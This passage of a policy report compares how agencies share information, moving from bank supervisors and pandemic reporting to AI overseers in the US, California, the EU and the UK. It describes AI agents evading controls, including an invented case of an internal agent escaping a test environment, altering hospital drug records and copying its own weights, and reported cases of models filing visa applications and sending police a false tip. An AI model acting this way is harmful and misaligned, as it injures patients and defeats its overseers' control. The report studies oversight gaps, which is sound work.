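The merger ended one agency's need to defend its turf, but it left the supervisor and the insurer separate, and their different jobs had caused much of the trouble at Washington Mutual. The OCC also lives mainly on fees from the banks it supervises, as the OTS did. A smaller reform in July 2010 addressed the problem more directly, when the FDIC and the other supervisors replaced their agreement on special examinations. The new agreement gave the FDIC more grounds for entering a bank and let it keep staff at the largest ones. These terms have not had a comparable test at the OCC, because the three large banks that failed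 in 2023 had other supervisors.

Dodd-Frank also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, in which the Treasury secretary and the heads of the main financial regulators meet to look for dangers to the whole financial system. This was roughly what Representative Perlmutter had wanted after Lehman. The council may ask its members for data, and the act preserves any legal privilege in what they share, but it only authorises them to share and does not require it.

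An Office of Financial Research within the Treasury supports the council. It can collect data from financial firms and even subpoena them, but it has no such power over the regulators. What the two bodies have obtained depends a good deal on how the law is written:

- Large hedge fund advisers have filed confidential reports with the SEC since 2012, and the act requires the SEC to make these available to the council. The research office uses them to publish statistics on the industry.
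- For years no regulator had full data on repos, the short-term loans against securities on which Lehman had depended. The research office eventually wrote its own rules, in 2019 and 2024, to collect much of the missing data from firms.
- New repositories recorded trades in swaps, a kind of derivative. Before the council or another regulator could get data from a repository, it had to promise to cover the costs of any resulting lawsuit, which public bodies generally could not do. Congress repealed this condition only in December 2015.

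The swaps rule is a good example of agencies being unable to share, and Congress created it in the same act that was meant to improve sharing. The hedge fund reports show that requiring an agency to give specific information to a named recipient can work. Voluntary cooperation was less consistent. A council can convene agencies, but each still decides most of what it shares. In 2016, GAO still had to recommend that the Federal Reserve and the research office agree on common goals for monitoring risk and hold regular discussions about that monitoring.

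### Reporting powers after the pandemic

Hospital reporting is close to an experiment, because the federal government lifted the requirement to report and later restored it. American hospitals had to report COVID-19 admissions until the end of April 2024. Reporting then became voluntary, and many hospitals stopped. From 1 November 2024, Medicare required them to report COVID-19 again, and also influenza and another respiratory virus.

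Hospitals had much the same computers and staff in May 2024 as in April, so those that stopped reporting could still have done it. They presumably saw reporting as a burden on themselves that benefited somebody else. However, the hospitals were sources of information, not agencies, so the result shows more about getting information into government than about sharing it within government.

Federal law stopped requiring laboratories to report COVID-19 results when the public health emergency ended in May 2023. The CDC then dropped some of its local measures of the disease and relied more on a sample of laboratories. It still had to negotiate data agreements with the states, but it began replacing separate agreements for each disease with broader ones.

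Better equipment did help. Before the pandemic, fewer than 200 health facilities could send case reports to health departments automatically from their electronic records. By 2023, more than 25,000 could. Federal money paid for much of the work, but Medicare also began requiring hospitals to take part in 2022, so here too better equipment came with a requirement to use it.

There is even less evidence from the United States on the final step, when states report to the federal government, which is where most of the delays of 2020 occurred. A state can receive reports instantly and still decide not to pass on names.

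### What wider sharing cost

In 2010 an Army private, now named Chelsea Manning, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. She could copy them from a base in Iraq because the State Department had put them on a classified military network, partly in response to demands after 2001 that agencies share more.

According to *A Brief History of the Information Sharing Environment (ISE)*, security leaders did not respond to the leak by slowing the pace of sharing. But that history was promoting the programme it describes, and the State Department withdrew its database of cables from the military network soon after the leak. The longer-term response was milder. Executive Order 13587, which President Obama signed in October 2011, set up a steering committee on sharing and safeguarding information and a task force on insider threats. Agencies were to monitor their users more closely rather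 than simply reduce their number.

In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, turned out to have posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects on Discord, a chat service. His job was to maintain a computer network, and he had no need to read the intelligence on it. He was later sentenced to 15 years in prison.

The Air Force's inspector general found that some of the leaker's superiors had known about his suspicious searches but had not reported everything they knew, partly because they feared that security officials would overreact. This mistrust led people within a single unit to withhold information, which prolonged the leak.

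These cases support the fears of those who hold secrets, but they are a much stronger argument against giving many people access than against telling a few. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each person with access has a one in a million chance of leaking a file in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is then about 0.5 percent with 5,000 readers and 39 percent with 500,000. Most of the benefit probably comes from the first few thousand readers, who work on the subject, while the risk grows with every reader added. The CIA could have told the FBI about Mihdhar without giving anywhere near 500,000 people access.

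### The 2025 order against "information silos"

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243. It required agencies to give full and prompt access to unclassified records to officials he or the agency heads designated, and to remove rules that hindered sharing those records. The order was also meant to secure "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated purpose was to find waste and fraud.

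There is some evidence that orders to share can work. The Treasury used to pay benefits to dead people partly because the law did not let it see the Social Security Administration's full list of deaths. Congress granted it temporary access, and the Treasury reported in January 2025 that this had prevented or recovered $31 million in improper payments within five months. But the statute covered only one list, one recipient and one purpose, while the 2025 order covered nearly all unclassified information.

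The current limits on sharing tax records date from 1976, when Congress tightened the law after the Nixon White House had tried to use the tax authorities against its enemies. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to give immigration authorities the addresses of people under criminal investigation. Immigration authorities then asked for about 1.28 million addresses and received roughly 47,000 in August. In November a federal judge in Washington, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, suspended the policy. She found that the IRS had probably broken the law, which requires a proper request for each person. In February 2026 an appeals court declined, in a separate case, to block the underlying agreement.

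Other courts have also divided over what agencies may pass on:

| Data | What the courts had done by February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Social Security records | A judge limited access by a White House cost-cutting team, but the Supreme Court let it resume in June 2025 while the case continued |
| Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) | A judge barred its use for immigration enforcement in the states that sued, then allowed basic details such as addresses from January 2026 |
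| Food assistance | A judge stopped the government from cutting off money to the suing states that refused to hand over recipients' data |

Most of these lawsuits challenged particular transfers, and by that date no court had struck down the order itself. The Social Security case also produced evidence of the risk. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the court and acknowledged that team members had shared data through an outside server the agency had not approved.

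The episode is evidence that orders can work. The IRS had guarded its records for decades, yet it gave up tens of thousands of addresses within months. The difference from 2004 was probably enforcement, because the White House wanted the data and senior officials who resisted such demands in early 2025 were leaving their posts. This suggests that a determined president can overcome both turf protection and fear.

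The 2025 transfers of IRS and Medicaid data to immigration authorities are also the best recent argument for keeping agencies' records separate. People gave the IRS and Medicaid their addresses to pay tax and see a doctor, and the government had long told them it would not use the information to deport them. If immigrants react as Hispanic crime victims did under Secure Communities, some will stop filing returns or seeking treatment, including people the transfers do not cover. An official who refused to share data in 2025 might have been obeying the law rather than defending turf, and a reform that punishes every refusal would punish officials in both cases.

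### Why success is hard to measure

Two decades of reform have not settled which methods work. In *How Do We Know What Information Sharing Is Really Worth?*, written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Jackson (2014) reviewed attempts to find out. He found little research and passionate arguments on both sides, which together had produced a "stunted policy debate". Most evaluations counted activity, such as the number of records in a database, searches per day or agencies taking part, and few measured whether sharing had prevented any crimes.

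Supporters of fusion centres relied on success stories, which critics interpreted differently. A 2012 Senate staff report concluded that the Department of Homeland Security had "little to show" for its spending on the centres. Even a real success is hard to credit to one system, because the officer might have received the same information another way.

RAND's review treats success as four steps. Someone must bring the relevant facts together, notice them, understand them and act in time, and the chance of success is the four steps' chances multiplied together. If those chances are 50, 60, 50 and 80 percent, the government stops 12 percent of plots. Suppose a reform raises the first to 90 percent, but the extra reports halve the second to 30 percent. The government then stops only 10.8 percent, even though every measure of sharing has risen. Something like this may have happened before the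 2009 plot, when analysts struggled to search several large databases on top of their daily work.

Reforms are even harder to evaluate when the events they aim to prevent are rare. Suppose a serious attack gets through once every five years on average, and a reform either halved that rate or did nothing. The chance of five years without such an attack is 61 percent if the reform worked and 37 percent if it did nothing. After five years without one, someone who began 50 percent confident that the reform worked should be only 62 percent confident.

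Information sharing can improve clearly when the task is narrow. New Jersey's police wrote a program that automatically filled in federal requests to trace guns, using details officers had already entered elsewhere. Within six months, according to figures that RAND quotes, compliance rose from 9 percent to more than 85 percent, and more than 15 indictments followed. Officers had apparently skipped the requests just because they disliked typing everything twice, so compliance rose without anyone changing their attitudes to the federal government.

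Jackson recommends comparing similar officers or agencies that use a system to different degrees, and asking what would have happened without it. Such studies would also have to count harms. A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, and a loss of privacy is hard to value in money. GAO did not weigh benefits and harms this way for its high-risk list, so its removal of information sharing from the list in 2017 shows that agencies completed agreed tasks, not that they prevented more attacks.

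### Which remedies worked

The most successful reforms specified what data to share, with whom and why, and paid for a way to send it. Examples include gun traces, death records, hedge fund reports and electronic case reports. Most of these reforms also gave whoever held the data little choice. These cases support the view that agencies withhold data because they lack the means to share it, at least when the data is routine. But the hospitals that stopped reporting in 2024 show that equipment does not help much when its owner gains nothing from sharing.

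General orders did worse. The 2004 act created useful structures and gave the NCTC access that nobody had before 2001, but its hardest parts stalled once no official was pressing for them. This fits the turf and fear explanations, though neglect would look the same from outside. The 2025 order moved data much faster because refusing had become dangerous, but it also moved legally protected data. Enforcement seems to be what makes a broad order effective, and it overcomes justified refusals as easily as unjustified ones.

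Mergers and councils changed less than their designers hoped. Rivalry continued inside the director's new office, and the conflict between supervisor and insurer continued after the OTS was abolished. This modestly supports the mistrust view, since merging agencies or having them meet in councils does not help much while their missions still differ. Rewards are the least tested remedy, although two of the five explanations imply that they should matter most.

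## What AI overseers know and what they may pass on

The reforms that worked best required one agency to give particular data to another. Few of the rules for AI overseers do this. An AI overseer is a public body that tests, regulates or investigates advanced AI systems, or receives reports about them. As of December 2026, most of the rules let the overseer decide who else should know, and some let the developer decide whether any overseer should know.

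To predict what an overseer will share, it helps to know whether developers must give it information or do so voluntarily, whether it is required or only allowed to pass on what it learns, and whether it can punish the developer itself.

### Federal bodies in the United States

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the federal government. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until it was renamed under President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order did not change any statute or impose duties on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

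CAISI depends on developers' consent to test their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. A software security executive quoted by CPO Magazine said the center also had voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

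In 2024, NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their AI models. It didn't publish the full terms, so outsiders can't tell which other agencies may see the results. Whatever the terms, the Trade Secrets Act limits what officials may pass on from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which handles the testing and cannot fine anyone.

The center is also small. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the center to report to it informally. That gives the White House a way to hear about test results, but it doesn't help agencies without such an arrangement.

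The NSA has a larger formal role. In June, Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed several departments to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order requires suitable confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for this access.

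The order requires the NSA to build the benchmark, but it doesn't require developers to submit models, and it expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. Breaking Defense overstated the order's reach when it reported that there was "no opting-out of the NSA oversight". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the more serious criticism that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its errors.

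The order allows the government to share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not mention state offices, and classified results could go only to state officials with a clearance. The order is more definite about software flaws, setting up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find and check them and coordinate the distribution of fixes. A hospital might therefore learn from the clearinghouse how to repair its software without learning which model found the flaw.

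The nondisclosure terms are hard to judge. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the testing framework, but it did not disclose the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

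CAISI has working links with defence, energy and intelligence bodies. In November 2024, under an earlier name, it set up a task force on national security testing with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others. In August 2026 NIST signed a memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department's Office of Science, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes its purpose as advancing AI work under a science programme, not exchanging incident reports.

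On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for developers, the closest thing to a federal incident system. They cover control incidents, in which an AI agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should meet any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA, and should voluntarily tell both CAISSI and the NSA's center about control incidents and near misses. If developers tell both, neither body has to rely on the other to pass the news on, but a developer can still tell only one of them, or neither.

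A newer body, the Super Intelligence Force, might eventually change this. President Trump created it in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its vice chairs include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. The force adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to finish its work.

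The Super Intelligence Force coordinates other agencies and has no known power to demand information from developers. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the announcement did not specify the force's authority. It also gave the force no role in enforcing the voluntary safety accord that six technology companies signed with Trump on 29 September. In MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, Senator Mark Warner complained that nobody yet knew whether Clayton's role would include reviewing the most advanced models.

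Under its charter, the force is to examine whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Even with such a federal requirement, a further rule would be needed to determine which agencies could see the reports.

In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that it will pursue foreign agents, criminal organisations and fraudsters who compromise American AI. The targets are mostly not developers, but a developer deciding what to tell Clayton's group now has to consider that the group works with prosecutors.

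### California and the other states

California compels developers to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

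- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which requires a single incident to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

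If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force with jurisdiction. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 does not require it to tell the office.

The office also receives confidential summaries from large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. Developers send these every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries may be the most useful documents any state holds, since they can describe models that nobody outside the company has used.

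SB 53, passed in 2025, treats incident reports and summaries of internal risks differently. The office or the state's attorney general "may transmit" incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The same permission covers reports from employees who assess safety risks. It does not mention the summaries, which the office must restrict to staff "with a specific need to know". The 9/11 Commission blamed the same rule for keeping Hazmi's name from the FBI.

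No provision requires the office to send an incident report to anyone. The list of possible recipients doesn't include other countries, and "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means agencies in California. The exemption of both sorts of document from the state's public records law doesn't itself forbid sharing them with other governments, but no clause authorizes California officials to send them abroad.

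From 1 January 2027 the office must publish an annual report that combines and anonymises information about the incidents. Other overseers can read it, but a yearly summary without names is of little use to someone trying to stop a particular model. The office cannot punish a developer, and only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

Two less noticed clauses of SB 53 could reduce what developers tell California. The first allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the designated standard then complies with SB 53's reporting rules, even if the standard doesn't require it to tell California anything. The second says that SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing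 contract forbade a developer to disclose something that SB 53 required it to report, the contract would presumably prevail. The terms of these contracts are private, so it is unclear whether any of them does this.

SB 53 also gives the federal government a way to learn about dangers without the state's help. A developer may not retaliate against a safety employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger and reports it to the attorney general or a federal authority.

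New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. Each additional state system adds an office that may hold a report the others lack, although a developer that has to write one report can easily send copies.

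### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act gives much stronger powers to its main overseer, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models itself, order them to restrict or withdraw a model, and propose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

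Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines from two days for infrastructure disruption to 15 days for serious harm to health.

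National market surveillance authorities police AI products in each member state. Under Article 73, companies that supply high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices, must report each serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The authority must then notify the Commission immediately. This is the clearest duty to share in any of the AI laws described here, because it specifies who holds the information, who must receive it and what it covers. It will have little effect for now because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

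The AI Office has no equally clear duty to send reports the other way. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the general-purpose model inside, it can ask the AI Office for help. Article 75 gives the AI Office at most 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant, but the authority has to know enough to ask. The FDIC had a similar problem when it needed evidence of risk before it could see Washington Mutual's files, although the OTS did not face a 30-day deadline.

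Article 78, on confidentiality, requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. They may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. Under the same article, these duties don't affect authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings. An official in the AI Office who cites Article 78 as a reason to refuse a national authority is therefore probably leaving out that provision.

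The article adds a mild form of originator control for information that authorities exchanged in confidence about certain high-risk systems used by police, border or asylum authorities. If disclosing this information would endanger public or national security, the recipient must first consult the national authority that supplied it. That authority can object but cannot veto the disclosure.

The rules are stricter for sharing with countries outside the EU. The Commission and member states may give a foreign regulator confidential information only where necessary and only under a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

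### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute (AISI) in London is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models by agreement with developers and has no statutory powers, so it can't demand a model, require an incident report or fine anyone. It can share its findings with other parts of government as far as its agreements and the ordinary law of confidence allow.

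By contrast, British regulators of particular industries can punish the firms they supervise and compel them to answer questions, but few deal with AI developers directly. A bank might have to tell the Financial Conduct Authority that an AI agent had moved customers' money by mistake, but the agent's developer would usually have no such duty.

These regulators often have more difficulty than AISI in passing on what they learn. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes it a crime for the financial regulators to disclose confidential information without the consent of the firm that supplied it and of anyone else it concerns. The law allows exceptions for listed purposes and recipients, so an official who wants to tell AISI about the bank's agent has to find an exception that applies or ask the bank for consent. A separate statute restricts what the data protection regulator's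 staff may disclose. AISI can receive information from developers but has no power to demand it, and regulators that do have the power to demand information may be unable to share it with AISI.

### Between countries

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI institutes. Its members have tested models together and compared methods. The network is a forum rather than a regulator, and joining it does not oblige members to report incidents to one another.

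The American and British institutes had signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, agreeing to share information about models' capabilities and risks. When NIST announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August, it said it planned to work closely with the British institute on feedback to the companies. Developers therefore knew that the British institute might see some test results. A report that CAISI received from California under SB 53 would not be a test result, so this doesn't settle whether CAISI could share it with the British institute.

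The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Each government can share only what it knows and chooses to disclose. If a developer told no federal agency about an incident, American officials could not report it to China.

### How the overseers compare

| Overseer | How it gets information | Passing it on | Main limits | Can it punish developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
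| CAISSI | Voluntary agreements and reports | May share within the law and its agreements | Trade Secrets Act, nondisclosure terms | No |
| NSA | Voluntary access to covered models | May share assessments with developers and researchers | Classification, nondisclosure terms | No |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Compulsory reports | May send incident reports to state bodies and the federal government | Need to know for internal-risk summaries | No, but the attorney general can sue |
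| EU AI Office | Compulsory reports and its own investigations | Must answer some requests from national authorities | Article 78 | Yes |
| EU national authorities | Compulsory reports, once the high-risk rules apply | Must notify the Commission of serious incidents | Article 78 | Yes, for the systems they police |
| UK AISI | Voluntary agreements | May share within its agreements | Duty of confidence | No |
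| UK sector regulators | Compulsory, from the firms they supervise | May share for permitted purposes | Criminal penalties for improper disclosure | Only those they supervise |

Most overseers that developers can trust not to punish them have no right to information, while the AI Office has that right and can also impose fines. California's Office of Emergency Services is the exception because it receives compulsory reports but cannot impose penalties itself. It can, however, pass a report to the attorney general, who can go to court.

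### Tracing an invented incident

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco sells a frontier model in Brussels and London. It has signed the EU's code of practice and has testing agreements with CAISSI and AISI. On Monday 7 December 2026, its staff discover that an agent the company was running internally on this model got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of a firm that manages drug records for hospitals. The agent altered some of the records, and a patient in Brussels and another in London received the wrong dose and were seriously harmed. The staff have shut the agent down, and the hospitals have corrected the records.

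| Body | Who could tell it | Must they? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The developer | Yes | 12 December under the code |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The developer | Yes | 22 December |
| Data protection authorities in Brussels and London | The hospitals | Yes, about the altered records | 72 hours after the hospital finds out |
| Belgian market surveillance authority | The developer or the AI Office | Only "as appropriate" | None fixed |
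| CAISSI and the NSA | The developer or California | No | None |
| UK AISI | The developer or CAISSI | No | None |
| New York | The developer | Not before the RAISE Act takes effect | None |
| Chinese government | The US government | No known duty | None |

The incident counts under SB 53 because the developer lost control of a model and people were injured. The law does not require the injuries to have happened in California. If patients had still been in danger on 7 December, the developer would also have had to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. For the patient in London, that authority might well have been the British police.

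The AI Office hears sooner, because the code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. If the agent had been running on an unreleased model, the developer might have had an argument against reporting, because the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. However, a break-in at a hospital supplier would be hard to describe as research.

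In London, the hospital has to tell the data protection regulator about the altered records if the changes put patients at risk, but it may not know that an AI agent made them. The regulator then has a report of what looks like an ordinary break-in, while AISI may have test results showing that this model tends to escape from test environments. Each has information that would help explain the other's, but neither has a reason to ask for it. The NSA and the FBI were in much the same position before September 2001, except that here the developer knows the whole story and has no legal duty to tell the regulator or AISI.

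AISI could also learn of the report through CAISI, but only if California chooses to send it to CAISI and CAISI chooses to pass it on. Suppose, with invented figures, that California sends the report 70 percent of the time and that CAISI then tells AISI 60 percent of the time. AISI would hear this way in 42 percent of cases. If the developer independently tells AISI in half of all cases, AISI never hears in 29 percent of them. Requiring California to send every report to CAISI would lower this to 20 percent, and requiring the developer to tell AISI would lower it to zero if the developer obeyed.

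Under these assumptions, 29 percent is probably too low, because the two routes are not fully independent. A developer that keeps the incident from AISI is also likely to ask California and CAISSI to keep it confidential. The AI Office will know by 12 December, but it can share confidential details with London only under a suitable confidentiality arrangement.

If the developer had caught the agent after it copied the model's weights to an outside server but before it reached the drug records, nobody would have been hurt, and California's rule on stolen weights would not apply because it requires death or injury. The developer would have to report to the state only if the agent had used deception to get past its controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer makes the first judgement on both points. Signatories to the EU's code would still have to report within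 five days, because the code counts a model's copying of its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. The American federal practices call for reports of near misses, but these are voluntary. The AI Office could then be the only overseer to know that a frontier model's weights had left the company.

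## Which incentives to withhold will operate among AI overseers

When the law lets an AI overseer decide whether to share information, its decision depends on what its officials expect to gain or lose. Most of these bodies are too new to have much of a record, so predictions about them rely largely on how older agencies behaved. The incidents of 2026 provide a few direct observations, and one in Australia is unusually well documented.

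### New bodies with unsettled boundaries

In the earlier cases, turf mattered when agencies had overlapping jobs with no settled boundary, or when they competed for the same superior's attention. American AI oversight meets both conditions. Between 9 and 16 October 2026, developers heard of three different federal routes for reporting incidents.

The first came after Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a homicide. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) contains the response from the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. They said that notifying the government was "not optional", but they did not say what would happen to a company that did not.

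The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and, by the White House's account, did not discuss any new laws or rules. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build a reporting system for developers. CAISSI, the NSA and CISA released the voluntary practices the next day. It is unclear whether Michael's system will replace, draw on or compete with them.

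Each of these recipients could come to see itself as the government's main source on AI incidents, and the Force's leaders can take what they learn to the president. If Sales is right about influence, an NSA analyst who spots a pattern in two reports would rather brief the White House than let CAISSI do it. This is an inference from the arrangement, not from anything the agencies have done.

When agencies' responsibilities overlap, a job can also go undone, as happened with Lehman Brothers. All four of the Force's leaders have other full-time jobs, and its term is short. An agency that dislikes the Force's plans can wait for the term to end, as agencies could with the programme manager of 2004.

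Washington and the states each have a reason to be guarded with the other. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed letting state officials intervene in a company's work if they judged that its models might go rogue. ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026), a news digest from an Australian research institute, adds that he offered the plan as a template for federal rules. A state office that feared for its law might send Washington its conclusions to show that the law was useful, but withhold the underlying reports. The OTS treated the FDIC in much the same way. But the Force also told developers to cooperate with state law enforcement, so the federal side isn't uniformly hostile.

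Busuioc's research suggests that national authorities in the European Union will withhold information if the AI Office seems likely to get the credit for their work. An authority could do this without openly breaking the law, by reading "serious incident" narrowly or by waiting until it had finished its own inquiry to decide whether an incident counted. Nobody can check this prediction until the postponed high-risk rules apply.

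Turf rivalry gives agencies much less reason to withhold information from a leader than from one another, because telling him things wins his attention. In late November, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. He then called for "global guardrails", according to ASPI's *Anthropic cracks quantum-safe maths — in theory* (2026). AISI also publishes some of its findings on AI agents that take unsanctioned actions, so other overseers can read them. Neither the warning nor the published findings show whether AISI tells British regulators more than it tells the public.

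### Fear, and reports that are dangerous to read

Officials withheld information out of fear when they could be penalized for sharing but not for staying silent, and nobody had told them clearly where the limits were. The rules for AI overseers create the same conditions, since officials can be prosecuted for an improper disclosure and usually have no duty to share.

AI adds a risk that bank examiners did not face. If a detailed account of how an agent got past its controls leaked, it could help somebody else do the same and cause harm far beyond the company. The speed at which people can exploit flaws makes this risk worse. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between a software flaw being detected and being exploited has fallen from about two and a half years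 to about 10 hours. His figures are rough, but the time has probably shortened.

A shorter window makes both leaks and delays more harmful. For the public, the two effects might cancel out, but an official will probably become more cautious about sharing, because a leak is easier to trace than a failure to share. So far this is an inference from the rules, not from officials' testimony.

An overseer can often avoid the problem by leaving out the method. A hospital regulator needs to know that a certain model can reach outside systems and whether the developer has fixed the fault, but it rarely needs the steps the agent took. The technical agency that has to repair the fault does need those steps, but it is only one recipient.

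### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Confidentiality was a good reason to withhold information when the source could choose whether to talk and the recipient could punish the source. Both conditions hold when a testing body that depends on AI developers' consent has information an enforcer wants. The inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair or deceptive business practices, is the clearest current example.

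The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The inquiry began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. It sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing material and privacy policies. In *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Curi (2026) cited an unnamed source who said that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and that the FTC planned to make top executives testify.

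CAISSI has tested both companies' models by agreement, and it would have good reason not to share what it learned with the FTC. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable for any harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks. A developer that expected CAISSI to pass information to him might run fewer risky tests with CAISSI, or explain less about how they went.

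The FTC can also get most of what it wants without CAISSI. In 2025 it used its powers to obtain non-public information from several companies about children's safety on their chatbots (Axios, *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*, 2025). CAISSI could still add test results that compare several companies' models by one method. It could also tell the FTC what to ask for, which might be more useful than the documents.

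By the earlier calculation about sources, if a test report is worth half as much to the FTC as to CAISSI, sharing it benefits the government unless developers hold back more than a third of what they give CAISSI. But if the FTC could get four-fifths of its half directly from developers, CAISSI's copy would add only a tenth of the report's worth to CAISSI, and sharing would benefit the government only if developers held back less than about 9 percent.

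Losing one of CAISSI's five reported partners would reduce its information by 20 percent if all five contribute equally. Sharing reports with the FTC would be worthwhile despite that loss if the FTC had no other way to get them, but not if it could get most of their value on its own. Losing a few sources would matter much less to an agency with thousands of informants.

A developer might not leave its agreement, though. Refusing tests would look bad so soon after six technology companies promised the president that they would police themselves, and the companies benefit from learning about their models' faults. They may also assume that the FTC will see the documents anyway. A developer that kept its agreement but gave CAISI later access and shorter answers would be harder to detect than one that left.

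The FTC's statute requires government departments to give the commission their records about a company when the president directs them to. CAISSI could therefore refuse a request from Ferguson but not an order from Trump. The Trade Secrets Act would probably not prevent the transfer, because the FTC's statute would authorise it.

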